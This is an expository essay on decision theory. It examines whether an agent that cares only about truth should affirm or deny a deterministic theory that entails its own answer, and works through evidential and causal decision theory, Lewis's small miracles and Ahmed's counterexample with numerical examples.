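# Choosing the True Answer When Your Evidence Entails Which Answer You Will Give

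## Answering a question when only truth counts

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Most of its stock examples concern money, health or prison terms, but in a few the agent must answer a question, wants only to answer it correctly, and finds that its answer bears on which answer is correct. In the hardest cases the connection is logical, because the agent has good evidence for a theory of the laws of nature and the past which, if true, entails what the agent will answer.

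Elga's (2021) *Confession of a causal decision theorist* opens with a person who cares only about speaking the truth and is confident that a particular deterministic theory is true. Someone asks whether the theory is true, and the person must answer "yes" or "no". Elga thinks it seems obvious, even before one adopts a theory of choice, that rationality requires "yes". He also proves that a wide family of decision theories cannot combine this verdict with another that causal decision theorists value highly, and this conflict is the confession in his title. Explaining why anyone would hesitate to answer "yes" requires some setup, so it helps to start with the ordinary case, where there is no reason to hesitate.

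### Credence and the value of a true answer

A *credence* is an agent's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). P(C) is the agent's credence in a claim C. *An Introduction to Evidential Decision Theory* represents all the possible worlds (the complete and consistent ways things might be) as a region, with area standing for confidence. A claim is the part of the region where it is true, and the credence in it is that part's share of the total area.

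Now take an agent whose only goal is to give a true answer, i.e. a *truth-directed* agent. It can affirm C or deny C. A true answer is worth 1 to it and a false answer 0. The *expected value* of an option is the average of the values it might yield, with each value weighted by its probability. If the agent's credence in C is 0.9, then:

- affirming is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
- denying is worth 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

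In general affirming is worth P(C) and denying is worth 1 − P(C), so affirming comes out ahead exactly when P(C) is above one half. This yields the *evidence-following rule*: affirm a claim if its present credence is above one half, otherwise deny it. (At exactly one half the two answers do equally well, and the rule's preference for denial is only a way to break the tie.)

The calculation can use 0.9 in both lines only if C is just as likely to be true when the agent affirms it as when the agent denies it. For a claim about last night's rain, this assumption is too obvious to state.

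Horowitz's forthcoming book *Guesswork* (2026), on what it is for degrees of belief to be accurate, builds a theory on forced choices of this kind. For Horowitz, a guess is an all-or-nothing answer to a question with two options, one of which the agent must pick. The agent may already be sure of the answer, or may think the guess is probably false. Asked to choose between "the moon is made of green cheese" and "the next seven cars outside the window will all be green Toyotas", a sensible person picks the Toyotas while expecting to be wrong. Horowitz also sets aside other aims people have when answering, such as sparing someone's feelings, protecting a birthday surprise or being informative. A guesser aims only at truth, so when asked where a law student will enrol, they have no reason to prefer "Yale" to the safer "Yale or Harvard", even though "Yale" rules out more.

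On this account, credences *license* guesses. Under Horowitz's principle for the plain case, Simple Questions, an agent facing two propositions may guess the one in which it has higher credence, or either if the credences are equal. Someone 75% confident that the path home lies to the left should guess "left". When the choice is between C and its negation, this is the same as the evidence-following rule, except in ties. A companion principle for guesses under a supposition uses *conditional* credence. The credence in B given A, written P(B | A), equals P(A and B) divided by P(A) when P(A) is above zero. If a colleague has either a cat or a lizard, "cat" is the better guess because cats are more popular, but "lizard" is better on the supposition that the pet is green.

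Horowitz also gives a more general definition, on which a state of belief licenses a guess if a fully rational agent in that state could make it for the purpose of answering truly. Roughly, one may guess in whatever way seems to offer the best chance of answering truly. For rain, pets and paths home, this definition agrees with Simple Questions, because the guess does not affect the facts. The two can disagree when the guess does affect the facts. An agent might be highly confident of C and also see that a denial of C, if it gave one, would be certain to be true. Simple Questions would still license affirming C, but the dispute is over whether affirming offers the best chance of answering truly.

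### How laws and a past state entail a choice

A claim A *entails* a claim B when there is no possible world in which A is true and B is false. For example, "she lives in Lyon" entails "she lives in France". If A entails B, then P(B) is at least as high as P(A), and P(A | not-B) is 0. In the example, the probability that she lives in Lyon, given that she does not live in France, is 0.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a world is deterministic if its laws, together with a full description of how things stand at one time, logically entail how things stand at all later times. In the entry's example, Ted goes to the fridge for a beer during a football game. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws of nature entail that he gets it, because they entail the entire physical state of the world that afternoon, including Ted. The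 description has to cover the whole world because anything left out, such as an asteroid on its way to Ted's house, might interfere. Entailment is a relation between claims, so it holds even if no person or computer could have worked out in 1900 what Ted would do.

Answering a question is a physical event, just like fetching a beer, so the same holds for a truth-directed agent. Let L be a set of deterministic laws, and let H be the claim that L and the state of the world at some past moment together entail that the agent affirms. Let X be the conjunction of L and H. Then X entails that the agent affirms. In Elga's example, the past moment is the first moment of 1900, and the agent affirms by raising a hand.

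H is the claim that the actual past state was one of those from which L would lead to an affirmation. It is a claim about the past alone and does not entail that L is true, so in a world with other laws, H could hold and the agent could still deny. L by itself also leaves the answer open, since a different past could have led to a different answer under the same laws. Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, warns against confusing claims like H with the claim that the past *causes* the agent to answer as it does. That causal claim entails the answer by itself, so the agent arguably has control over whether it is true, but the agent has no control over the state of the world in 1900.

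### Causal, evidential and logical dependence

The claim X depends on the agent's answer in one sense and is quite independent of it in another, so the senses need separating.

Dependence is *causal* when one thing affects another, as when studying for an exam raises the chance of passing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of *merely evidential* dependence. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, the result is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but it doesn't affect that toss. Dependence is *logical* when the truth or falsity of a claim entails, or follows from, the agent's choosing a particular option. Suppose the tenth claim on a list of ten is "the agent affirms all ten claims on this list". That claim entails that the agent affirms the tenth. If the agent denies it, its falsity follows logically, with no causal process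 needed.

X is like the tenth claim on the list. Elga stipulates that the agent is certain its choice has no causal influence on the laws or the distant past. Still, there is no possible world in which X is true and the agent denies it.

### Three formulas for expected value

Theories of choice differ over which kinds of dependence an agent should consider. Below, v(A, S) is the value of the outcome when the agent takes option A and the world is in state S, and the sums run over a set of states exactly one of which obtains.

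- Savage: the value of A is Σ P(S) × v(A, S)
- Evidential decision theory (EDT): the value of A is Σ P(S | A) × v(A, S)
- Causal decision theory (CDT): the value of A is Σ P(K) × v(A, K)

In Leonard Savage's 1954 formulation, the probability of each state is the same for every option. This gives the wrong result if the states are badly chosen. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook, describes a student who values passing after studying at 1, failing after studying at −8, passing without studying at 5 and failing without studying at −2. If the states are "pass" and "fail", not studying has the higher value in both, so Savage's formula ranks it above studying whatever the probabilities. These states are badly chosen because studying affects whether she passes.

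EDT, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, fixes this by using the probability of each state given the option. If the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not, studying is worth 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and not studying is worth 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6. An option's value under EDT is how glad the agent would be to learn that it was going to take that option.

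Only causal dependence matters in CDT. In the philosopher David Lewis's version, given above, each K is a *dependency hypothesis*, a claim that fully specifies how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present choice. The formula has the same form as Savage's but restricts what can count as a state. One of the student's K's would be "she would pass if she studied and fail if she did not", and whether she studies has no effect on which K is true. Other versions, from Robert Stalnaker and from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, weight each state by the probability that it *would* obtain if the agent took the option.

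For a yes-or-no question about C with the 1/0 payoffs, if the states are C and not-C, Savage's formula gives the values already computed, P(C) for affirming and 1 − P(C) for denying. EDT gives P(C | the agent affirms) for affirming and P(not-C | the agent denies) for denying. If the truth of C is independent of the answer in every sense, EDT and CDT both give the same values as Savage's formula.

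The standard case where EDT and CDT disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would take both. With 95% confidence in the prediction, EDT values one box at 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two boxes at 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000. Under CDT, the agent should take both, because the contents are settled and the second box adds $1,000 whatever they are. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) puts the threshold for disagreement between the theories at a reliability of 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. After more than fifty years, philosophers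 still have no consensus on which choice is right. Defenders of taking one box point out that people who do so mostly leave rich. Defenders of taking both reply that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would always advise it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) treats the argument from riches as depending on how strongly an agent's decision theory influences what the predictor foresees.

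EDT and most forms of CDT share a structure that Elga calls *suppositional* decision theory. To evaluate an option A, the agent supposes that it takes A, which turns its credences P into new probabilities P_A, with P_A(A) = 1. The value of A is its expected value under P_A. The theories differ over how to get from P to P_A. In EDT, P_A is P conditional on A. In the counterfactual versions of CDT, P_A(S) is the probability that S would be true if the agent took A. Lewis's version averages over the dependency hypotheses K, so P_A(S) is Σ P(K) × P(S | A and K). In every case P_A must be a probability function, so whatever A entails also has probability 1 under P_A, and whatever A rules out has probability 0. Savage's formula doesn't require this, because it doesn't involve supposing that an option is true.

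Causal decision theory (CDT) would have the agent hold the laws (L) and the past (H) fixed while it compares affirming with denying. Holding fixed what the agent can't causally affect is harmless in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor can err and every combination of choice and box contents is possible. It causes more difficulty under determinism. *Decision-making under determinism*, a 2014 post by Schwarz, attributes this to the fact that things outside an agent's causal control can jointly entail something within it. Here, L and H together entail that the agent affirms, so there is no possible world in which both hold and the agent denies.

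### Five ties between a claim and its answer

Schwarz notes in *Two Puzzles About Truthfulness* that a complete theory of deterministic laws and initial conditions must entail either that the agent affirms the theory or that the agent does not. If the theory, X, entails that the agent affirms it, a denial is sure to be true, because denying X guarantees that X is false. An affirmation could be true or false, because the agent can also affirm X in worlds with different laws or initial conditions. If X instead entails that the agent denies it, an affirmation is sure to be false, and a denial could be true or false.

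Equivalence is stronger than one-way entailment. A claim equivalent to its own affirmation is true if the agent affirms it and false if the agent denies it, so either answer is correct. A claim equivalent to its own denial is false if the agent affirms it and true if the agent denies it, so either answer is wrong. This is not a paradox, because the claim has a definite truth value whichever answer the agent gives. Cases where the *falsity* of a claim entails an answer need no separate rows, because one can replace the claim with its negation and swap affirming for denying.

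In the table below, an answer is "sure" to be true (or false) if it is true (or false) in every possible world where the agent gives it, however likely the agent is to give it. Each example is a candidate for the tenth claim on a list of ten, and the agent must affirm or deny every claim on the list.

| Tie between the claim and the answer | Example of a tenth claim | If the agent affirms it | If the agent denies it |
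|---|---|---|---|
| No tie | "It rained in Oslo last night" | Could be true or false | Could be true or false |
| The claim entails affirming | "The agent affirms all ten claims"; X | Could be true or false | Sure to be true |
| The claim entails denying | "The agent denies all ten claims" | Sure to be false | Could be true or false |
| The claim is equivalent to affirming | "The agent affirms the tenth claim" | Sure to be true | Sure to be true |
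| The claim is equivalent to denying | "The agent denies the tenth claim" | Sure to be false | Sure to be false |

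## When the favoured theory entails the agent's own answer

A denial of X is sure to be true, which matters mainly when the agent has good evidence for X. In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz describes an agent with strong evidence for a set of deterministic laws and strong independent evidence for the relevant claim about the past. He suggests that God might have told the agent about the past. The agent must signal whether it accepts the two claims together, and it wants its signal to be true. Schwarz's intuition is that the agent should signal acceptance. He adds that the evidence need not be misleading, so both claims may be true.

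### A worked example

Schwarz gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose an agent is 90% confident of L (P(L) = 0.9) and 95% confident that it will affirm X (P(affirm) = 0.95). Its confidence in L is the same whichever answer it gives, so L and the answer are independent.

To find P(X), it helps to see that X is true in exactly the worlds where L is true and the agent affirms. One direction is immediate, since X entails both. The other direction is a step in Elga's proof. Take any world where L is true and the agent affirms. That world was in some state at the first moment of 1900, and because L is deterministic, L and that state entail everything the agent later does, including affirming. So H is true in that world, and therefore X is too. This gives

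P(X) = P(L and the agent affirms) = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

The probability of H also depends on how likely the right sort of past would be if L were false. If that probability is 0.6, P(H) is 0.855 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.915, and the agent has strong evidence for L, H and their conjunction.

| Possibility | Probability | Is X true? | Is the agent's answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and the agent affirms X | 0.855 | Yes | Yes |
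| L is true and the agent denies X | 0.045 | No | Yes |
| L is false and the agent affirms X | 0.095 | No | No |
| L is false and the agent denies X | 0.005 | No | Yes |

Under the evidence-following rule, affirming is worth P(X) = 0.855 and denying is worth 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, so the agent should affirm. Under EDT, the agent conditions on each answer:

- affirming is worth P(X | affirm) = 0.855 / 0.95 = 0.9
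- denying is worth P(not-X | deny) = 0.05 / 0.05 = 1

So under EDT the agent should deny. The two rules give similar values for affirming but very different values for denying. The evidence-following rule gives denying only 0.145 because it counts the worlds that make up the other 0.855 against it. It uses those worlds to measure how a denial would fare, even though the agent affirms in all of them.

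### Why supposing an answer favours denial

The same argument applies to any suppositional theory, not only EDT. The agent evaluates denying on the supposition that it denies, which rules out X, so P_deny(X) = 0 and denying is worth 1. Affirming is worth P_affirm(X), which is at most 1. Denying therefore does at least as well as affirming, and strictly better unless the agent is certain of X on the supposition that it affirms. Schwarz notes that this holds "no matter how exactly the supposition works". Elga uses the same fact in his impossibility proof when he assigns probability zero to L and H together on the supposition that the agent keeps its hand down.

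Counterfactual versions of CDT differ only in the value they assign to affirming. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* describes two accounts of what would have happened if someone in a deterministic world had acted differently. On David Lewis's account, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small violation of the actual laws would have occurred. On Cian Dorr's, the laws would have held throughout, but microscopic details of the past would have differed.

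The accounts disagree about the worlds where L is true and the agent denies X, which have a probability of 0.045. On Lewis's account, if the agent had affirmed X in those worlds, L would have been false, and so would the affirmation. On Dorr's account, L would still have been true and the past would have been one that leads to an affirmation, so X would have been true. Affirming is therefore worth 0.855 on Lewis's account and 0.9 on Dorr's, assuming that L would have stayed false in the worlds where it is false. Denying is worth 1 on both.

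Some versions of CDT give no verdict. Brian Hedden, whom McNamara quotes, considers dependency hypotheses that may specify anything the agent's act does not cause, including history and the laws. Some of these hypotheses are inconsistent with some of the agent's options, which leaves the value of those options undefined. A theory that gives no verdict does not support affirming X. To rank denying X below affirming it, a theory has to assign a value to denying X while X is true, either by admitting impossible worlds or by using X as a state in Savage's formula.

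Denying X is never worse than affirming it, and is sometimes better. If L is true, whichever answer the agent gives is correct, because H is true if the past was one that leads to an affirmation and false if it was one that leads to a denial. If L is false, X is false and only a denial is correct.

This argument uses L and not-L as its states, and the agent has no causal influence over which is true. With these states, Savage's formula gives 0.9 for affirming and 1 for denying, but with X and not-X it gives 0.855 for affirming and 0.145 for denying. So even a theory that doesn't involve supposing that the agent takes an option can favour denial, depending on which states are used. McNamara requires every state to be consistent with every option, which excludes X but allows L. A defender of the evidence-following rule has to explain why the agent should hold X fixed when one of the agent's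 two possible answers is inconsistent with X.

### Who can have evidence for X

X entails that the agent affirms, so

P(X) ≤ P(affirm) = 1 − P(deny).

An agent that is sure it will deny X must therefore have a credence of 0 in X, however good its evidence for L. An agent can think X is probably true only if it thinks it will probably affirm X. In the example, P(X) is 0.9 × P(affirm), so part of the evidence for X is evidence about the agent. If the agent thought affirming and denying equally likely, P(X) would be 0.45 and the evidence-following rule would recommend denial, as EDT does. EDT's figures would still be 0.9 for affirming and 1 for denying.

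One might hope that this dissolves the puzzle. An agent that knows it follows EDT expects to deny X. It then has no evidence that favours X, and its evidence supports denying X. The two rules agree, and the agent doesn't have to deny a theory it has good reason to believe.

This works for that agent, but many agents don't know how they will answer. An agent may be undecided between the two rules, or it may know from experience that it usually follows the evidence. McNamara assumes roughly this kind of agent, one that is certain that the past and the laws determine its choice but uncertain which choice they determine. Such an agent can consistently have a credence of 0.855 in X.

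The puzzle also survives because an agent that is sure it will deny can still be 90% confident of L. If L is true, the past was one that leads to a denial. Such an agent gives no credence to X but a great deal to another theory with the same laws and a different past. The inequality thus allows strong evidence for a theory that predicts a denial, though not for one that predicts an affirmation.

### A theory that predicts its own denial

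Let H′ be the claim that L and the state of the world at the past moment together entail that the agent denies the theory in question. Let X′ be the conjunction of L and H′. Suppose again that P(L) = 0.9 whichever answer the agent gives, and that the agent is now 95% confident that it will deny X′. By the same reasoning, X′ is true in exactly the worlds where L is true and the agent denies X′, so P(X′) = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855.

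If the agent affirms X′, its answer is sure to be false. If it denies X′, its answer is true only if L is false, which has a probability of 0.1 given that the agent denies. Under EDT, affirming is worth 0 and denying 0.1, so the agent should deny X′ and expect to be wrong. The evidence-following rule gives 0.855 for affirming and 0.145 for denying, as it did for X, so it recommends affirming, an answer that cannot be true.

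| Answer | If L is true | If L is false | Value under EDT | Value under the evidence-following rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirm X | True | False | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Deny X | True | True | 1 | 0.145 |
| Affirm X′ | False | False | 0 | 0.855 |
| Deny X′ | False | True | 0.1 | 0.145 |

In both cases, the answer makes a difference only if L is false. If L is true, either answer to X is correct and either answer to X′ is wrong. If L is false, both theories are false and the agent should deny them. A complete deterministic theory must predict one answer or the other, so an agent that follows EDT will deny every such theory. More evidence for L doesn't change this. Even at P(L) = 0.999, the value is 0.999 for affirming X and 1 for denying it, and 0 for affirming X′ and 0.001 for denying it. The two answers to X tie only if the agent is certain of L given that it affirms X, and the two answers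 to X′ tie only if it is certain of L given that it denies X′.

Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, discuss a close relative of X′. A scientist who cares only about truth is almost certain of some deterministic laws and must endorse or deny them in a paper. A physicist friend then reports that the laws, if true, determine that the scientist will not endorse them. Williamson and Sandgren call it "clearly absurd" to endorse the laws after this news. In their version of CDT, an agent ignores any outcome that it knows would violate the actual laws. Endorsing is then worth 0, and denying is worth the scientist's credence that the laws are false. The same method would give denying X a value of 1, because it discards the outcome in which X is true and the agent denies it.

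They also stipulate that the friend's news leaves the scientist's credence in the laws unchanged. By the inequality, this is possible only if the scientist is at least as confident of not endorsing the laws as of the laws themselves. The example is therefore a real conflict only for a scientist who already expected not to endorse the laws. A scientist who had fully expected to endorse them would have to become much less confident that they are true, and denying them would then follow the evidence in the ordinary way.

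Elsewhere in the paper, Williamson and Sandgren argue against a rival theory by claiming that "No decision theory should tell you to bet against your credences". This is the evidence-following rule. But a scientist who denies the laws after hearing from the friend is betting against a credence close to 1, so if Williamson and Sandgren's verdict about the friend's news is right, the rule needs an exception.

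Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, argues directly for such an exception. He rejects the Causal Betting Principle, which he takes from Arif Ahmed. Under this principle, an agent offered two bets with the same stakes on claims it cannot affect should bet on the more probable claim. In Kment's counterexample, raising an arm is a bet that yesterday's state and the actual laws necessitate *not* raising it, and leaving the arm down is a bet that they do not. The agent thinks the first claim is more probable, so by the principle it should raise its arm, and it is then sure to lose. Kment compares this kind of choice to betting that one is not taking that very bet. But if determinism is true, an agent that leaves its arm down also loses, so an agent certain of determinism would have no reason to prefer either bet.

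Kment's own theory agrees with EDT when the agent is certain that the laws and the past determine its choice, even if it doesn't know which choice they determine. The two can come apart when the agent is unsure whether its choice is determined at all. In one of his examples, the agent must assert or deny a deterministic law and has these credences:

- 0.6 that the law is true and, with the past, entails a denial
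- 0.1 that the law is true and, with the past, entails an assertion
- 0.3 that the law is false and the agent's choice is a matter of chance

Kment chooses the chances so that the law is equally likely to be true whichever answer the agent gives. Under EDT, asserting the law is then worth 0.7 and denying it 0.3. Kment argues that the agent should deny it. When the agent considers asserting the law, it should set aside the possibility that entails a denial. That leaves 0.1 for the law being true and 0.3 for its being false, so the law is 25% likely to be true. When the agent considers denying the law, it should set aside the possibility that entails an assertion. That leaves 0.6 for true and 0.3 for false, so the law is false with a probability of one third. Denying is therefore more likely to be right, even though the agent thinks the law 70% likely to be true, and the law would still be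 70% likely given that the agent asserted it. Kment finds this plausible on reflection. It is much harder to accept than the verdict about X′, where affirming has no chance of being right.

### The record of agents who deny

The best argument for denial is that agents who deny are right at a higher rate. Suppose 1,000 agents have the credences in the first example, and those credences match the frequencies. About 950 affirm X, and 855 of them are right. The other 50 deny X, and all are right. With X′, about 950 deny it and 95 of them are right, while the other 50 affirm it and none are right. An agent that wants only to answer truly would therefore seem to have every reason to deny.

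The denial of X is also sincere. An agent that denies X, and knows that it is doing so, has a credence of 0 in X by the time it has answered, since P(X | deny) = 0. By contrast, an agent that affirms X′ says something it doesn't believe, because it learns from its own answer that X′ is false.

Most people already accept this kind of reasoning in simpler cases. McNamara opens with a bet that pays $1 if the past and the laws determine that the agent accepts it, and loses $1 if they do not. An agent certain of determinism should accept, which McNamara likens to accepting free money. Nobody asks the agent to estimate first how likely it was, before the offer, that the past and the laws would lead to acceptance. If the agent can ignore that estimate here, it is not obvious why it should matter so much when the question is whether X is true.

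A point Schwarz makes about such bets may explain the difference. If a bookmaker pays out by watching what the agent does, the payoff depends on the act, which the agent controls, and not on the distant past. McNamara's bookmaker could work this way. Someone scoring answers to X could do so only in part, because they could mark a denial correct at once but would have to find out whether L is true before scoring an affirmation.

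### What the evidence supports before the choice

On the other side, X is a claim about the laws of nature and the distant past, and the agent is certain of having no causal influence on either. X was true or false long before anyone asked about it. The evidence for X is as good as evidence gets, and the agent's task is to report whether X is true. No denial of X is correct because the agent noticed a flaw in the evidence. In 45 of the 50 cases, L is true and the denial is correct only because the past was one that leads to a denial.

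If X is true, the agent affirms it. So every agent for whom X is true answers correctly, and none of them follows the recommendation to deny X. An agent can follow it only in worlds where X is false and the evidence for X is misleading. This makes the deniers' perfect record less impressive, though it doesn't show that the recommendation is bad advice.

Schwarz raises a different objection, about combinations of claims, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, a 2023 post on J. Dmitri Gallow's theory of counterfactuals. On that theory, an agent confident of the laws and of the initial conditions should accept a separate bet on each, but the theory gives no verdict on a single deal that combines the two. Schwarz asks how rationality could require accepting the separate bets but not the combined one.

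EDT has a similar problem. This example uses the figures from the first one, and raising a hand is the affirmative answer to whatever question the agent is asked. Affirming L is worth 0.9 and denying it 0.1. Affirming H is worth 0.96 and denying it 0.94. Affirming that both are true is worth 0.9 and denying it 1. The agent would therefore affirm L and affirm H but deny their conjunction.

This is odd but not decisive, because the evidence-following rule can lead to the same pattern. An agent with a credence of 0.7 in each of two independent claims has a credence of 0.49 in their conjunction, so it should affirm each claim and deny the conjunction. But that agent denies a conjunction it thinks is more likely false than true, whereas the agent that follows EDT denies one it thinks is 85.5% likely to be true.

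The strongest reply to the deniers' record is to count a different set of agents. Suppose physicists hand an agent a sealed envelope containing a complete deterministic theory. The agent is 90% confident that the theory is true, conditional on either answer, and thinks it is equally likely to affirm or deny. If the theory is false, its prediction of the agent's answer is right half the time. While the envelope is sealed, affirming has an expected value of 0.9 under EDT and denying has 0.1, so the agent should affirm.

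Now suppose the agent opens the envelope and reads the theory. If the theory predicts that the agent will affirm it, affirming is worth 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95, and denying is worth 1. If it predicts that the agent will deny it, affirming is worth 0 and denying is worth about 0.05. An agent that follows EDT would therefore affirm the theory before reading it and deny it afterwards, whichever answer it predicts. An agent that uses the evidence-following rule has a credence of 0.9 before and after reading, and affirms the theory both times.

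About 900 of 1,000 agents who habitually affirm whatever theory they read are right, compared with about 100 of 1,000 who habitually deny it. Habitual deniers are always right when the theory predicts that they will affirm it, but only about 50 of them read such a theory. The other 950 read a theory that predicts denial, and about 900 of those theories are true. So whether the record favours denial depends on whether one compares agents who have read the same prediction or agents with different habits.

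A defender of EDT can reply that the agent is choosing an answer, not a habit. About 50 of the 1,000 habitual affirmers read a theory that predicts a denial, affirm it anyway, and are all wrong. An agent in that position gains nothing from the success of the other 900. It wants to answer this one question truly, and it has no chance of doing so by affirming the theory it has just read.

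## When the agent bets on deterministic laws alone

The theory X entails the agent's answer because it combines deterministic laws (L) with a claim about the past (H). L alone leaves the answer open, so it seems that an agent with good enough evidence for L should affirm it, like any ordinary claim. EDT gives this result, but Arif Ahmed argued in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013) that CDT does not.

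Elga calls his version of Ahmed's case "Betting on the laws". The agent's total evidence favours L over its negation. The agent raises its hand to affirm L and keeps it down to deny L. As before, it cares only about answering truly and is certain that it cannot causally influence L or the distant past. Elga stipulates that the regularities in L have no exceptions, which rules out the reply that L might hold despite an occasional violation.

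Suppose, as before, that P(L) = 0.9 whichever answer the agent gives and that P(affirm) = 0.95. Under EDT:

- affirming L is worth P(L | affirm) = 0.855 / 0.95 = 0.9
- denying L is worth P(not-L | deny) = 0.005 / 0.05 = 0.1

The evidence-following rule gives the same two values. So an agent that follows EDT affirms L but denies X, with the same credences in both cases. If the agent supposes that it denies, X is ruled out, but L is still 90% likely, because a different past could have led to a denial under L.

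### Lewis's small miracles

Counterfactual versions of CDT need an account of what would have happened if the agent had given the other answer. McNamara notes that causal decision theorists almost always use the account in Lewis (1979), *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*.

Lewis begins with an ambiguity. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel. So one could also argue that if Jim asked, there would have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis calls this reasoning from a changed present to a changed past *backtracking*, and sets it aside in favor of the standard reading, on which the quarrel still happened.

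To explain the standard reading, Lewis compares possible worlds by their similarity to the actual one. Roughly, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true if C holds in the most similar worlds where A happens. In his main example, the laws are deterministic and President Nixon does not press a button that would start a nuclear war. Lewis considers four worlds in which Nixon presses it:

- History is exactly the same until shortly before. Then a few extra neurons fire in Nixon's brain, in violation of the actual laws, and he presses the button. The laws hold from then on, and the war follows.
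- The actual laws hold throughout. Under determinism, two worlds with the same laws are alike always or never, so this world differs from the actual one even in the remote past.
- A small violation leads Nixon to press the button, and another stops the signal in the wire. There is no war, but his fingerprints are on the button and his gin bottle is emptier.
- A small violation leads Nixon to press the button, and a vast number of others then erase every trace that he did.

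It seems clear that there would have been a war, so Lewis needs the world with the extra neurons and the war to count as the most similar. He gets this result by ranking the criteria for similarity. The first is to avoid large, widespread violations of law, the second is to maximize the region in which the facts match exactly, and the third is to avoid small violations. Approximate similarity counts for little or nothing.

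Lewis calls the violations *miracles*, but no world violates its own laws. The neurons violate the laws of the *actual* world, so those laws do not hold in the world where they fire. Suppose L is true and the agent affirms it. In the most similar world where the agent denies L, the distant past is the same and a small miracle leads to the denial. The miracle would be an exception to L, and L allows none, so L is false in that world.

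Critics have questioned whether the ranking works even for everyday cases. In *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (2000), Elga argued that the ranking often fails to make the past independent of the present. The argument against CDT needs only the result Lewis wanted, that the distant past would have been the same.

### Why denying comes out ahead

A counterfactual version of CDT values each answer by the probability that it *would* be correct if the agent gave it. Lewis's account gives the following verdicts.

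| Possibility | Probability | Would affirming L be correct? | Would denying L be correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L is true and the agent affirms | 0.855 | Yes | Yes, because L would have been false |
| L is true and the agent denies | 0.045 | No, because L would have been false | No |
| L is false and the agent affirms | 0.095 | No | Yes |
| L is false and the agent denies | 0.005 | No | Yes |

Affirming is worth 0.855 and denying is worth 0.855 + 0.095 + 0.005 = 0.955. In general, affirming is worth P(L and affirm), and denying is always worth P(not-L) more. Stronger evidence for L narrows this gap but can't reverse it. At P(L) = 0.999, the values are about 0.949 and 0.950, so the agent should still deny L.

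The last two rows assume that if L is false, it would still have been false had the agent given the other answer. Schwarz also assumes this, and thinks it should hold in almost all worlds where L is false. A possible exception is a world that obeys L apart from one violation just before the agent affirms L. The most similar world where the agent denies L might be one where the violation never occurs, so L would be true and the denial wrong.

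Even without the assumption, affirming L never does better than denying it. Williamson and Sandgren reconstruct Ahmed's argument for this. Suppose affirming L would be correct.

- If the agent does affirm, L is true. L would then have been false if the agent had denied it, so a denial would also have been correct.
- If the agent denies, then in the most similar world where it affirms, L is true and the distant past is the actual one. So L and the actual past entail that the agent affirms. But the agent denies, so L must actually be false, and the denial is correct.

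Denying is therefore correct in every case where affirming would be. McNamara adds that CDT *requires* denial if the agent gives any credence to the possibility that L is false whichever answer it gives. *Against Counterfactual Miracles* (Dorr 2016) reaches the same result without relying on miracles. Its argument requires only that the agent be certain that some complete description of an early stretch of history would be true whatever the agent did.

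Most of the 0.955 comes from worlds where L is true and the agent affirms it. In those worlds, denial gets credit for a violation of law, although the agent is certain that it cannot influence the laws. Agents who actually deny L have a much worse record. Of 1,000 agents whose credences match the frequencies, about 50 deny L, and 45 of them are wrong. When the claim was X, all 50 were right. So the best argument for denying X counts against denying L.

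Schwarz imagines a colleague asking such a denier whether they accept L, given all the evidence. The denier would have to reply that they do believe L, but had no way to signal the truth because L would have been false if they had affirmed it. They could add that the colleague should be grateful, because their denial kept the colleague's own affirmation of L from being false.

Expecting to deny L does not help either. That would make X improbable, but the agent can still be 90% confident of L. If P(affirm) falls to 0.05, affirming L is worth 0.045 and denying it is worth 0.145. Dorr points out that such an agent expects to speak falsely and is disappointed, but still regards denial as the less bad option.

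The same problem arises for choices that don't involve answering questions. Dorr describes Frank, a philosopher of physics who has spent his career defending L and wants above all not to have devoted it to a mistake. If Frank accepts Lewis's account and is confident of L, he should think that L would have been false if he had done anything other than what he does. His best option is then whatever he most expects to do. If he usually buys ten lottery tickets when he leaves the house, he has a reason to buy ten more. His opponent Nancy has spent her career denying L and wants it to be false. If Frank's arguments convince her, her best option is whatever she least expects to do. As soon as she becomes confident that she will take one option, she has a reason to take another.

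### Ahmed's argument against causal theories in general

A causal theorist could blame Lewis's account of counterfactuals and keep CDT. Ahmed tries to block this reply with two principles about causal independence that do not mention counterfactuals.

Kment rejects the Causal Betting Principle because of cases like X′. Under this principle, the agent should bet on L by affirming it, since L is more probable than its negation and the agent cannot affect either.

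The other principle, Weak Causal Dominance, compares worlds that match in every particular fact that is causally independent of the choice. If every world where the agent takes option A is at least as good as any matching world where it takes option B, the agent may take A. Ahmed argues that any theory that deserves to be called causal must accept this. If two worlds have the same past but the agent affirms L in one and denies it in the other, L cannot be true in both, because L and that past together entail a single answer. If L is true where the agent affirms it, L is false where the agent denies it, and both answers are correct. If L is false where the agent affirms it, the affirmation is wrong and the denial can do no worse. So the principle permits denying L, contrary to the Causal Betting Principle.

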